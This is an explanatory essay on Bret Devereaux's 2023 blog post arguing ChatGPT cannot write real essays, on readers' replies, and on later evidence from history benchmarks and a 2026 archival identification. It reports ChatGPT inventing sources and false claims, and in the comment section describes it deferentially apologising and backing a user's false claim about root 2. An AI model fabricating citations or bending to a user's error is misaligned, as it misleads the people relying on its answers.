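# Replies to Bret Devereaux's 2023 post on ChatGPT, and how his claims held up

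## What Devereaux claimed in February 2023

In the blog post *Collections: On ChatGPT*, published on 17 February 2023, the historian Bret Devereaux argued that ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November, could not do the real work of writing an essay and need not disrupt a well-run classroom. Many readers disagreed in the comments, and nearly four years of newer models and classroom experience now provide evidence on the dispute.

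Devereaux studies the Roman army and economy. He was then a visiting lecturer at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (Vice, *ChatGPT Is So Bad at Essays That Professors Can Spot It Instantly*) and now teaches at North Carolina State University (his page *About the Pedant*). In a Twitter thread of 9 February, Devereaux (2023) reported that a student had handed him a ChatGPT paper five weeks into the semester. He wrote the post after that thread. Privacy law kept him from discussing the student's paper, so the post relies on answers he had ChatGPT write.

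### The ChatGPT of that month

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the program can continue almost any passage plausibly. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

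Devereaux put ChatGPT's training text at "some 570GB, reportedly", and said he could not find that OpenAI had been open about its contents. His argument does not depend on the figure, which matches GPT-3, an older model than the GPT-3.5 series ChatGPT came from. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gives 570GB as the size of only one part of the training data, a web crawl filtered down from 45TB. The rest was other web text, books and Wikipedia.

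A model with only this training continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI's remedy was human-feedback training, a later stage in which people write or rank answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure for a predecessor called InstructGPT:

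1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

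The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, except that trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Devereaux described this stage accurately, and concluded that nobody could trivially retrain ChatGPT on a big new dataset because the results had taken so much human work.

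ChatGPT had no web search at the time. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT?* describes it as "not connected to the internet" and having limited knowledge of anything after 2021. Devereaux used the free version, but paying would not have helped much, because the $20 monthly plan described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered only access at busy hours, faster replies and early use of new features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers got the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March, and OpenAI announced a first experimental browsing tool on 23 March.

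It also had no reliable way to tell true from false. OpenAI admitted at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and explained that the reinforcement stage had no source of truth to train against. A false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to ordinary statistics. Some facts, like a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has seen only once or never. It has still learned that sentences about birthdays contain confident dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues calculate that the model will give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training.

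The proof treats writing valid statements as harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that cannot tell them apart will also write invalid ones, and its error rate in writing will be at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying. Much of the problem remains after later training because most tests of language models reward guessing by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

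Devereaux disliked the word "hallucination". A hallucination is a distortion of perception, he wrote, so using the term assumes that the program has a mind before anyone has shown that it does. In his view, a program that invents a book title is working as built. Kalai and colleagues use the word but concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

### Words without referents

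Devereaux attributed the failures to what ChatGPT retains from its training data. He argued that it stores how often words occur together, how closely and in what order, but not definitions, facts or a perfect copy of the texts. In his analogy, it has read every book in the library once, distilled the statistics and "then burned the library". When asked when the First World War began, he argued, it can answer 1914 because the war's name, the date and words for starting tend to appear together, not because it knows when the war began.

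Devereaux argued that ChatGPT lacks referents, the real things that words stand for. Someone who hears "wool blanket" can recall how actual blankets feel or smell, and can check a sentence about blankets against that experience. Because ChatGPT has only the words, in his view, it cannot tell a book that exists from one that does not, and will cite either. He concluded, without qualification, that ChatGPT is "incapable of knowing anything at all".

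Devereaux anticipated the reply that a dense enough web of associations is a sort of knowledge. He answered that people also judge how reliable their associations are. For example, when an answer pops into someone's head, they may notice that it must be wrong or that they should look it up. He added that people correct their associations through experience of the things they are about.

Devereaux borrowed an image from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang to describe the quality of ChatGPT's output. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compared the model to a "lossy" compressed file, which throws away part of the original and fills the gaps with guesses. His example was a Xerox copier that made a sharp copy of a floor plan but wrongly printed the same area, 14.13 square metres, in three rooms of different sizes. Chiang also argued that GPT-3 had picked up a surface likeness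 of arithmetic without the rule for carrying the one, because it nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but managed only about 10% with five digits. But he took seriously the idea that the best compression might require understanding, since the shortest way to store a million sums is to store a calculator. Devereaux adopted the comparison to a lossy copy but didn't discuss that idea. He also wrote that ChatGPT had absorbed its training material "with perfect accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with the comparison.

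Devereaux presented himself as a "fully qualified end user" who could judge what the product did, and did not claim to understand the computer science. That gave him good authority to say that ChatGPT gets things wrong, but much weaker authority to say that nothing inside the program could count as knowledge.

### The four steps of an essay, and two tests

An essay, in Devereaux's definition, is a fairly short piece of writing that asserts a truth about something outside itself and assembles evidence for it. The writer has to:

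- observe the subject,
- analyse it and reach a conclusion,
- arrange the evidence so that its logic shows,
- communicate the result clearly and persuasively.

He judged ChatGPT "entirely incapable" of observing and analysing, and incompetent at arranging evidence. He found its writing fluent but generally worse than a well-trained human writer's. He argued that it could not observe because it could do no research and could at best give a blurred copy of other people's. In his view it could not analyse either, because analysis means reaching a new conclusion, or a conclusion about a new problem, and ChatGPT could only remix existing text. He said readers want the thoughts in an essay, and compared ChatGPT to a kindly neighbour who sees that you enjoy getting parcels and has empty boxes sent to your house. He allowed that it might be useful for formulaic legal and corporate documents, but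 thought the risk of uncaught mistakes made this a dangerous way to economise.

To test ChatGPT as a research tool, Devereaux asked it how Edward Luttwak's *Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* relates to Benjamin Isaac's *The Limits of Empire*. Luttwak argued that the emperors followed a coherent defensive strategy, and Isaac wrote his book to show that they had none. In the first paragraph of a 1990 review, which Devereaux found with one Google search, David Potter calls Isaac's book "a new and formidable challenge" to Luttwak. ChatGPT described both books, Isaac's poorly, and added that they "intersect in some ways". Devereaux then asked for Isaac's most prominent critics. ChatGPT left out Everett Wheeler, whose 1993 articles Devereaux regards as the most influential attack on Isaac, and listed four scholars who, he says, had only reviewed the book.

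Devereaux read the first answer as a failure of comprehension. He inferred that the information must have been in the training text, because otherwise ChatGPT could not have described the books at all, but he was only "pretty sure" that the journal with Potter's review was included. The test also used only one wording of one question, and OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer under one phrasing and answer correctly under another. The test shows that a student could not rely on ChatGPT for an easy question, but it does not establish why ChatGPT failed.

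His other test was an essay on "the causes of Roman military success in the third and second centuries BCE". He asked for 8,000 words, knowing the free version would stop short of that, because he wanted to see how ChatGPT would plan a long piece in its introduction. It planned three or four chunks, the first 224 words long, and he had to prompt it twice more to reach the end. He then marked the essay for factual accuracy.

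| Devereaux's verdict | Factual claims | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 18% |
| Badly distorted | 7 | 18% |
| Wrong | 24 | 63% |

The ChatGPT essay would have failed his class. OpenAI had announced improvements to ChatGPT's factual accuracy on 9 and 30 January, so this was not an early version of the product. Still, the count comes from one specialist marking one essay that he knew was machine-made, with no student essay for comparison. He conceded that "exact counting here will vary" and posted his annotated copy, so readers could dispute individual marks. The essay would still fail if a few claims were moved to different categories.

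### The classroom

Devereaux gave three purposes for his teaching essays. The least important is to make students think about a particular question, such as whether Alexander deserves to be called "great". The second is to practise forms of writing used outside universities, such as the 700- to 800-word op-ed. The most important is to practise forming an idea, supporting it with evidence and communicating it to someone else, which people need to do at work even if they never write another essay. He compared the assignment to having apprentices forge nails for practice, when the smith has no use for the nails. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT misses the practice and also breaks the cheating rules of practically every university.

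For the same reason, he rejected the advice to teach students to use ChatGPT. He argued that students who have it turn their outlines into paragraphs get no practice in communicating, and those who edit its drafts get no practice in thinking. Defenders of the technology often compared it to a calculator, and he replied that a calculator can do the arithmetic, but ChatGPT could not do the thinking.

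He admitted that a class essay suits ChatGPT better than a published one does, because hundreds of students have already written on the same famous people. But he argued that teachers could deter cheating by designing assignments well. If an assignment demanded proper citation, specific evidence and a clear thesis, ChatGPT's essay would need so much repair that cheating was hardly worth the effort. A prompt that vague platitudes can satisfy, he wrote, "is a bad prompt". He did expect closed-book essay exams taken online to become difficult, though having students write essays by hand in class would avoid the problem.

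He thought graders could catch the rest. They could easily check whether a cited work exists, and they could tell a student whose paper refers to unnamed works to produce them. ChatGPT also confused obscure scholars with famous ones who had similar names, and anyone who knew the field would notice its glaring factual errors. He was more tentative about AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They were "not fully reliable yet", but he suspected they would improve, because AI developers want to keep machine text out of their training data and search companies want to keep it out of their results.

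All this assumes that the grader has time and interest. Devereaux said that overworked or indifferent graders would miss these papers, and he worried in particular about teaching assistants and adjuncts (lecturers on short contracts) with huge piles of marking. Vice pointed out another weakness in the professors' confidence that month, which was that they would not know about any ChatGPT essays good enough to go unnoticed.

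### What he said about better machines

Devereaux said the post was about ChatGPT "in its current form". His points about the missed rebuttal, the 24 false claims and the fake citations concern one product in one month, so the performance of later models doesn't affect whether they were true.

He also argued that improving the same kind of machine would not be enough, because analysis, verification and logical organisation were not part of the program's structure and its training would not develop them. He said an electric can-opener never becomes a cell phone, however many small improvements its makers add. He also compared AI engineers to alchemists, who tried to turn lead into gold by chemical reactions. The alchemists learned a lot of chemistry, but gold has three fewer protons than lead and no chemical reaction removes protons. They could have made ever more convincing fakes without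 getting any nearer to gold. In his view, AI engineers do not know what a mind is, and they might likewise be perfecting an imitation of one in the hope that it becomes real.

These claims apply to later models if they are the same kind of machine, but Devereaux never said how much engineers could change before the result counted as a new one. He came closest when he described the program that original thought would need, which would have to observe the world for itself, analyse what it found and draw its own conclusions. A language model with a search engine attached could count as either an improved version of the old machine or an early version of a new one. His confidence also varied. He wrote that curing hallucination would "probably" take a new sort of machine, but by the end of the post an entirely new machine "would be necessary" for everything except communication.

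He also hedged repeatedly. He wrote that he was "not able to assess" what the technology might do in future, and that hallucination "may well be solved, but it may well not". He rather suspected that a machine that could observe and analyse was possible with the computing power then available, but added that "it doesn't seem certain that it is". In the alchemy passage he wrote only that the research "may be a dead end", and in the earlier thread he called ChatGPT inferior to a human mind "for now". He objected to people who told him that the improvement was inevitable and that he should redesign his courses around it in advance.

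## What readers replied in the first weeks

The first replies came from the blog's readers, in the comments under *Collections*. The 369 comments include a few answers from Devereaux, long arguments between readers and some advice on opening his annotated Word file. Comments continued after the first weeks, and one commenter linked to a *New York Times* story of 27 May about a lawyer whose ChatGPT brief cited invented cases.

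Many readers agreed with him, and some added their own examples of ChatGPT's failures. When one asked about Spartan defeats, ChatGPT answered that Athens beat Sparta in 404 BC, the year Sparta won the Peloponnesian War. Another found ChatGPT mostly right about baseball's obscure infield fly rule but hopeless on the much simpler force play, perhaps because fans seldom need to explain force plays in writing. Elsewhere, Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, wrote in a short note that *Collections* "absolutely nails" ChatGPT's capabilities, limitations and likely consequences.

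Even the critics mostly accepted that ChatGPT wrote bad history essays. They objected to Devereaux's explanation for this and to what he concluded from it.

### Word statistics and Markov chains

One commenter under *Collections* objected that Devereaux's account of ChatGPT as a store of word statistics would describe a Markov chain equally well. A Markov chain is an old kind of text generator that picks each word based on how often it followed the previous few words in a source text. After "the Roman", for example, it picks words such as "army" or "empire" in proportion to how often each followed that phrase. It ignores everything earlier in the passage and has no counts for phrases missing from the source text.

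The commenter then defined two made-up words, TYEMCMF as 19 and CMFIEIJH as 21, and asked ChatGPT for their sum. On the first attempt, ChatGPT replaced the words with the numbers and answered 40. No Markov chain could solve this problem, because it would have no counts for newly invented words.

The sum 19 + 21 probably appears in ChatGPT's training text, so this is weak evidence that it could add. It is better evidence that ChatGPT could apply a definition it had just been given to a new word, which is hard to explain by counting old word pairs. The same commenter reported that a language model could guess the most popular verdict on each post in a Reddit forum about bad behaviour 75% of the time. That figure means little unless we know how often the forum's most common verdict wins.

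The commenter also cited interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its outputs. Neel Nanda had trained a small network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. His clock had 113 numbers. The network first memorised the sums in its training set, and after much more training it began to get unseen sums right too. Nanda took its calculations apart and found roughly this method for adding *a* and *b*:

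1. The network turns each number into an angle, storing the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines these, using standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*).
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

The network does this for several values of *w* and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores highly for every value, so it gets the highest total. Nobody programmed this method into the network. Another commenter used the same finding to argue that learning a rule can be more efficient for a network than memorising cases. But Nanda's network was tiny and did only one task, and the first commenter admitted that nobody knew exactly how large models did arithmetic.

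Defenders of Devereaux answered critics by pointing to ChatGPT's mistakes. One cited Chiang's report that GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of five-digit sums right. Two random digits add up to nine or less 55% of the time, so the four rightmost columns will all need no carrying about 9% of the time (0.55⁴). A program that could not carry, except from the leftmost column, would therefore get about 9% of five-digit sums right. The defender concluded that the model had memorised what sums look like without learning how they work.

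The match is neat, but by the same reasoning GPT-3 should get only 55% of two-digit sums right, and Chiang reported that it got nearly all of them right. Memorisation could explain the difference. The person who posed the made-up-word problem thought the evidence was inconclusive, and asked whether a small child who can't reliably carry the one has no idea what arithmetic is.

Another defender thought the invented citations were more telling. The defender reasoned that a person needs at most one scolding to stop making up references, but ChatGPT still did it after OpenAI's trainers must have marked it down many times. The defender concluded that ChatGPT probably had no concept of the difference between a real source and a fake one. This argument assumes that the trainers noticed the fakes, although OpenAI had said that this stage of training had no source of truth.

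In a third example, a reader asked ChatGPT for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and got a correct one. When the reader then asked for a proof that it is rational, ChatGPT apologised for its earlier answer and repeated the same proof and conclusion. Someone replied that training on human feedback had made ChatGPT so deferential that it would invent support for a user's claim instead of contradicting it.

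These failures show that ChatGPT was unreliable in ways that people usually are not. But a program can learn some real rules and still apply them badly, so the failures don't show that it worked by counting words. One defender agreed that it was far more sophisticated than a Markov chain, but said it still only produced content resembling other content. Another, who knew the technology, was happy to call it "a very fancy version of a Markov chainer".

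### Prediction, understanding and gold

A second group of critics accused Devereaux of overreach. One of them wrote under *Collections* that Devereaux had said he could not assess the technology's future, but then declared that the structure of language models kept them from producing essays. The criticism is only partly fair, because he hedged many of his statements about the future. But he did say that incremental improvement would not be enough, and what he knew from using one product could not support that claim.

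The same critic complained that Devereaux had taken a side on what "understanding" means without mentioning the debate, and suggested that he would not tolerate this in a history essay. The critic said that every informed participant in the debate starts from a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner, exchanging written messages, could tell a machine from a person. The critic also argued that if understanding requires a stored definition, most people don't understand their own language, because native speakers often use a word correctly and then have to consult a dictionary when a child asks what it means.

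Another commenter said that Devereaux had rejected functionalism without discussing it. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it leads to, not because of what it is made of. On this view, a program could have beliefs. The commenter thought Devereaux was relying on John Searle's Chinese Room argument against functionalism. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He argued that following the rules does not amount to understanding, however good the answers are.

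A defender of Devereaux replied that he had denied only that ChatGPT's simple associations amounted to understanding, and had left open whether more complex ones could. A critic answered that the associations were not simple. A large enough network can approximate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, and at some point the most efficient way to predict text about the world may be to model the world. The defender's side responded that a mind must at least be able to recognise that some statements contradict each other, which the two sides could test, unlike "understanding".

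One commenter raised a separate objection to the alchemy analogy, arguing that gold has an exact definition, 79 protons in the nucleus, but "mind" has none, so something that behaves in every way like a mind might be one. The commenter added that the alchemists only wanted a metal with gold's familiar properties, so a perfect imitation would have been a success by their own standards. The commenter credited this point to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, but Putnam argued nearly the opposite, that a perfect lookalike with a different inner structure is not the same substance.

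The first part of the objection holds despite that mistake. Devereaux could say exactly what the alchemists lacked, but nobody can yet say what a program would need to have a mind. One reply was that the alchemists could test for gold by its colour, density and softness, so the honest ones knew they had failed. Another was that the objection assumes engineers can copy the behaviour of a mind without knowing how one works, which is what Devereaux doubted.

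A former AI researcher in the *Collections* thread thought Devereaux had also misread the field's aims. The researcher said that building a mind was the original goal of artificial intelligence but is now the goal of only a few subfields.

The appeal to Turing annoyed a paleontologist in the thread, who argued that psychologists have studied minds for much longer than computer scientists and deserve a say in what counts as a mind. The critic replied that they had never meant to exclude other fields and only wanted newcomers to learn the outlines of a debate before joining it. Both points seem right, and the second applies to Devereaux. He was entitled to reject functionalism, but he needed to tell readers that he was doing so.

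### How fast the models would improve

Another commenter on *Collections*, who said they had worked in AI research, agreed with all of Devereaux's observations but warned him not to underestimate the rate of progress. They wrote that ChatGPT would have been science fiction a year earlier, and that not long before that, language models could not produce coherent sentences. They believed the models kept improving as developers spent more on training, with no sign of diminishing returns, and expected ChatGPT's trouble with essays to disappear soon. They also said a friend's unreleased model could consistently out-argue lawyers, a claim readers could not check.

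One reader made a bolder forecast. If critics had to point out that computers wrote worse essays than undergraduates, the reader wrote, it could be only "a few years" before computers wrote better ones, and a few more before they wrote better than every human. The reader argued that computers are worse than people at any given task until they are better, as happened with arithmetic, spelling and the board game Go. Those precedents don't show when computers will overtake people at a new task, or that they must.

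One reply compared writing ancient history to designing aircraft. Engineers now test designs on computer models, but better cameras in wind tunnels revealed events that the models had left out, and the engineers had to revise the models. A program writing ancient history would likewise need new reports from excavations and collections, and someone would have to decide which mattered. The forecaster answered that computers can have cameras too.

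Another defender narrowed Devereaux's position to the prediction that no computer will match a competent essayist without some process for telling truth from falsehood. This person fully expected to live to see such a machine, with a language model as one part of it. The narrower claim is more careful than the original but harder to refute, because if a program wrote a good essay, anyone could say it must have acquired the process somehow.

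The two camps did not split neatly into optimists and pessimists. A machine-learning engineer who called the technology amazing thought it would "probably not ever generate new conclusions". A commenter who discussed programming bugs in detail did not expect language models to help much with software development any time soon, because the mistakes they were most likely to make were the most expensive kind to fix. A reader who thought human-style intelligence required a body and consciousness compared excited predictions about the next few years to creationism.

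In the most useful reply about the future, a commenter pointed to *Toolformer*, a paper from the same month about language models that learn to use tools, including a calculator and two search engines. The researchers had a model insert possible requests to these tools into ordinary text. They ran the requests, kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model further on the text with those requests included. Afterwards, when the model wrote a request in the middle of an answer, the software paused, ran the tool and inserted the result.

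The commenter noted that a suitable search engine could give such a model exact access to a research library. Devereaux had said that ChatGPT read the library once and burned it, and *Toolformer* showed a way to let a model consult the texts again. The paper kept the same kind of language model and the same aim of predicting text. Another reader thought a language model able to query a structured database of facts would be "truly earthshaking", but could not say whether building one would be trivial or take decades.

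### Repeating the tests

One reader asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot the question about Luttwak and Isaac. It answered that the relationship between the books was "one of debate and disagreement", and that Isaac denied that Rome had a grand strategy. Devereaux had wanted that answer from ChatGPT, and the reader asked him whether Bing's answer changed his mind.

Bing had a newer language model than ChatGPT and could also search the web, and either difference might explain why it did better. It might have found David Potter's review, or even Devereaux's post, which by then contained both the question and the correct answer. The rerun nevertheless counts against part of Devereaux's explanation. He had blamed ChatGPT's failure on a lack of comprehension, and said that Google worked better because a human did the reading. If Bing found the answer on a web page, it still had to pick out the right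 point and apply it to the question.

The reader then pressed Bing for five paragraphs, but admitted being unable to judge them. The paragraphs were fluent and took a clear position on the disagreement, but they wrongly described Luttwak's last phase of Roman strategy as a return to the offensive. Luttwak described it as a defence in depth, in which the Romans fought invaders inside the empire's borders. The essay concluded that both books had merits and flaws and recommended "a balanced approach", which is close to the noncommittal style Devereaux had complained about.

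Other readers doubted that a bad answer proves much. One explained in the *Collections* thread that a language model learns to continue text, so if most people online get a question wrong, its training rewards giving the same wrong answer. A wrong answer, unlike a correct one, can't show whether the model has a piece of knowledge, because a different prompt might bring it out. The commenter said that GPT answered more accurately when users told it to reply as Einstein than as a village idiot.

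Chess provided a better example of the same effect. Several readers laughed at ChatGPT's illegal moves, such as castling onto its own bishop. One then linked to an experiment in which the player repeated the full list of moves before every turn. With this prompting, ChatGPT played almost entirely legal games. It won 11 of 19, lost 6 and drew 2, with any illegal move counted as a resignation. The program had not changed, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the way people had asked. This matters a great deal for Devereaux's claim that the knowledge was not there, but hardly at all for a student with a deadline, because a tool that needs expert prompting is still unreliable.

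Better prompts helped less with the Roman essay that Devereaux had marked. A reader waited nearly two weeks, to forget his specific corrections, and then had ChatGPT rework the essay without any human editing. The reader, a self-described layperson, found parts of the new version "moderately more convincing", but no specialist marked it. It still contained invented quotations and sources.

When a reader hoped for a version that would link to the original sources, one defender replied that this was "literally impossible", because the model has no original sources and its methods could not point to them however much data it had. This defender expected no change until models could produce new and correct information themselves. The defender who had stressed the fake citations predicted that ChatGPT would "literally never learn" to stop inventing references, but said someone might build a different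 model with a truth-checking feature.

### Whether teachers would notice

A commenter who wanted colleges to allow ChatGPT challenged Devereaux to a blind trial. In a class of 18, a teaching assistant would remove the names from the students' essays and mix in 6 generated ones, and Devereaux would try to pick out the 6. The commenter guessed that he would catch 4 and wrongly accuse 2 of his weakest students. That would be better than chance, since picking 6 of the 24 essays at random would catch 1.5 on average. For a first-year class of more than 30, the commenter expected him to do no better than chance at telling a bad student's essay from a generated one.

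These numbers were all guesses, and the commenter didn't report testing them. Someone replied, unimpressed, that the comment itself resembled ChatGPT's work because it sounded authoritative but didn't engage with the post. Devereaux had indeed explained how he would spot a machine-written paper. But the challenge was still reasonable, because he had tested his method only on an essay he knew was machine-written.

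Some teachers were less confident than Devereaux. One commented on *Collections* that his examples were more coherent than some essays they regularly received, and doubted that they could pick out dull machine essays from a large pile of dull human ones. Another reader's schoolteacher friends said that ChatGPT's essays would earn a B or a C. They could not easily follow Devereaux's advice on assignment design, because a 14-year-old needs a familiar subject and a short, general essay. The reader feared that pupils would cheat their way through school and arrive at college unable to write.

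A mathematics teacher got a "decent enough" essay out of the Alexander assignment by telling ChatGPT which side to take. Devereaux had said that ChatGPT could not do the thinking, but with this approach a student would need to supply only one sentence of it. The teacher agreed with nearly everything else in the post and compared ChatGPT to calculators and online equation solvers, which had forced mathematics teachers to redesign some assignments.

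## Research, accuracy and original argument in later models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 25 days after Devereaux's post, and many stronger models followed. Devereaux had said that ChatGPT could not do research because it had read the library once and burned it. The bigger change for his argument was that models began to consult documents while they answered.

A search-connected model uses a search engine much as the model in *Toolformer* did. It writes a query and continues from the results, so it can quote and link to a page that was not in its training data. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, repeats this cycle. It reads a page, searches for a name or footnote it found there, and continues until it has an answer. Many agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

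This removes the limit that Devereaux described, but a model can still misread a page or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. Web search also reaches only what is online, and much of what historians use is still on paper or microfilm.

### The 1808 sketchbook

In autumn 2026 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, asked an agent who had made an anonymous sketchbook in Yale's Beinecke Library (Humphries 2026, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*). The sketchbook depicts an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours, and only three of those are dated. Humphries had spent many hours on the question since 2022 without answering it, and he chose it because he thought it would be impossible for the model.

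GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model he was testing before its release, named an artist in 22 minutes with very little prompting. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) gives the main steps:

1. The model found an entry for 6 June 1808 in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. It mentioned that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army, was leaving for the interior.
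2. The timing fitted the sketchbook, in which a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at modern Ottawa, bears the date 8 June.
3. In a footnote to a 2014 doctoral thesis, the model found a reference to a diary that Chabot had kept on the journey, which survived on microfilm. It predicted that the diary would confirm the identification.

Humphries ordered copies of the diary from the archives. Its handwriting matched the sketchbook's captions, and the dates and places agreed. On 18 June Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St Joseph on Lake Huron, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook. The diary, about 162 pages long, is also valuable in its own right to historians of the fur trade.

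This is a strong check because the model named the document that could prove it wrong before Humphries had read it. When Humphries repeated the experiment with Fable 5.2, a rival model from Anthropic, it also named Chabot but did not find the diary. A historian using only Fable would therefore have had a plausible name without proof.

Humphries wrote in the post that a human probably could not replicate what the model did. He soon softened this, telling Business Insider that people could have done the same investigation but would have taken far longer to check the hundreds of names in the sources, according to *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Humphries (2026) then reported in *The Implications of Fast History*, a follow-up dated 7 December, that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years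 earlier while preparing a museum exhibit. Zettek later found the diary too. They had published nothing about it, in print or online, so the model had no published answer to copy.

Some readers objected that the sketchbook was not typical of historians' work. Humphries replied that a professional public historian had been working on the same problem by a remarkably similar process, which makes it typical of at least one kind of historical work. That seems right, but this kind of work has one correct answer, which a document can settle. No such document can settle whether Rome had a grand strategy, the issue behind Devereaux's question about Luttwak and Isaac. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra reached a new conclusion, which was Devereaux's standard for analysis. Humphries's part was to choose the question, order the copies and compare them.

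Humphries found GPT-6.2 Astra's work sound, but its explanations were sometimes so cryptic that they looked wrong at first. He suspects that training aimed at mathematical proofs caused this. Devereaux had found almost the reverse in ChatGPT, whose writing was fluent but lacked substance. Humphries does not use AI for his own writing.

### Scores on history tests

One striking success doesn't show how often models get history right, and larger tests give mixed results. The Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* reports an early test, which researchers presented in December 2024. They built it from the Seshat Global History Databank, which holds more than 36,000 data points about 600 past societies. Each question had four possible answers, because the model had to say both whether a society had a certain feature and whether the evidence proved this directly or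 scholars had inferred it. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate across the four answers so that a model can't do well by always picking the most common one.

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the seven models, at 46%, and a small Llama model scored lowest, at 33.6%. Random guessing would score 25%. The models did best on the period from 8000 to 3000 BCE and worst on the centuries since 1500. GPT-4 Turbo came out in late 2023, so these results only show how models performed in the first year or so after Devereaux's post, when they were still as poor on specialist facts as he had said.

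Later models do far better on school examinations. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025, which combine short questions on sources with an essay of at least 600 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model did at least as well as 94% of the candidates. The exams and official answers are online, so some models may have been trained on them, though the scores changed little from the oldest exam to the newest.

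The mistakes are more informative than the totals. Six of the eight models failed every attempt at one question about chronological order because they made a mistake that history students should learn early on to avoid. They compared what the sources described instead of who wrote each one and in what circumstances.

The essay scores were nearly perfect, but the marking scheme can't show whether a model is able to make a historical argument. Some topics required the candidate to argue against a given thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side. Devereaux had complained about essay prompts that vague platitudes could satisfy, and this marking scheme has a similar fault.

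Gao, Wang and colleagues set a much harder test in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026). Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for 1,300 years, along with 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. The main tasks were to explain terms, set out facts and reason from evidence. On these, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, and most scored below 20. The newest models tested date from late 2025.

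The historians had removed the easy questions, so a score of 28 is less poor than it sounds. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on the reasoning questions. On explaining terms and stating facts, the models fell far behind historians who had access to reference works. Models were weakest at reconciling conflicting accounts, where most met no more than 12% of the criteria. That is the skill closest to Devereaux's question about the two books, though only 97 of the 10,891 criteria covered it. The marking also deserves some caution, because DeepSeek-R1, the language model that applied the criteria, was one of the 18 models tested.

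*Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 survey, reported that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. Gao and colleagues did test three models in both forms, and longer reasoning helped only one.

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

Looking things up did not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26 when the researchers prompted it to answer like a professional, but only 16 when they gave it retrieved documents. Gao and colleagues explain that the searchable collections held little good material on the subject, so the documents often distracted the models.

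### Invented sources

Models still invent sources, though they can now do it less often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. It made fewer errors because it guessed less, not because it knew more. This is evidence that training can improve a model's judgement of its own answers, which Devereaux had found lacking in ChatGPT.

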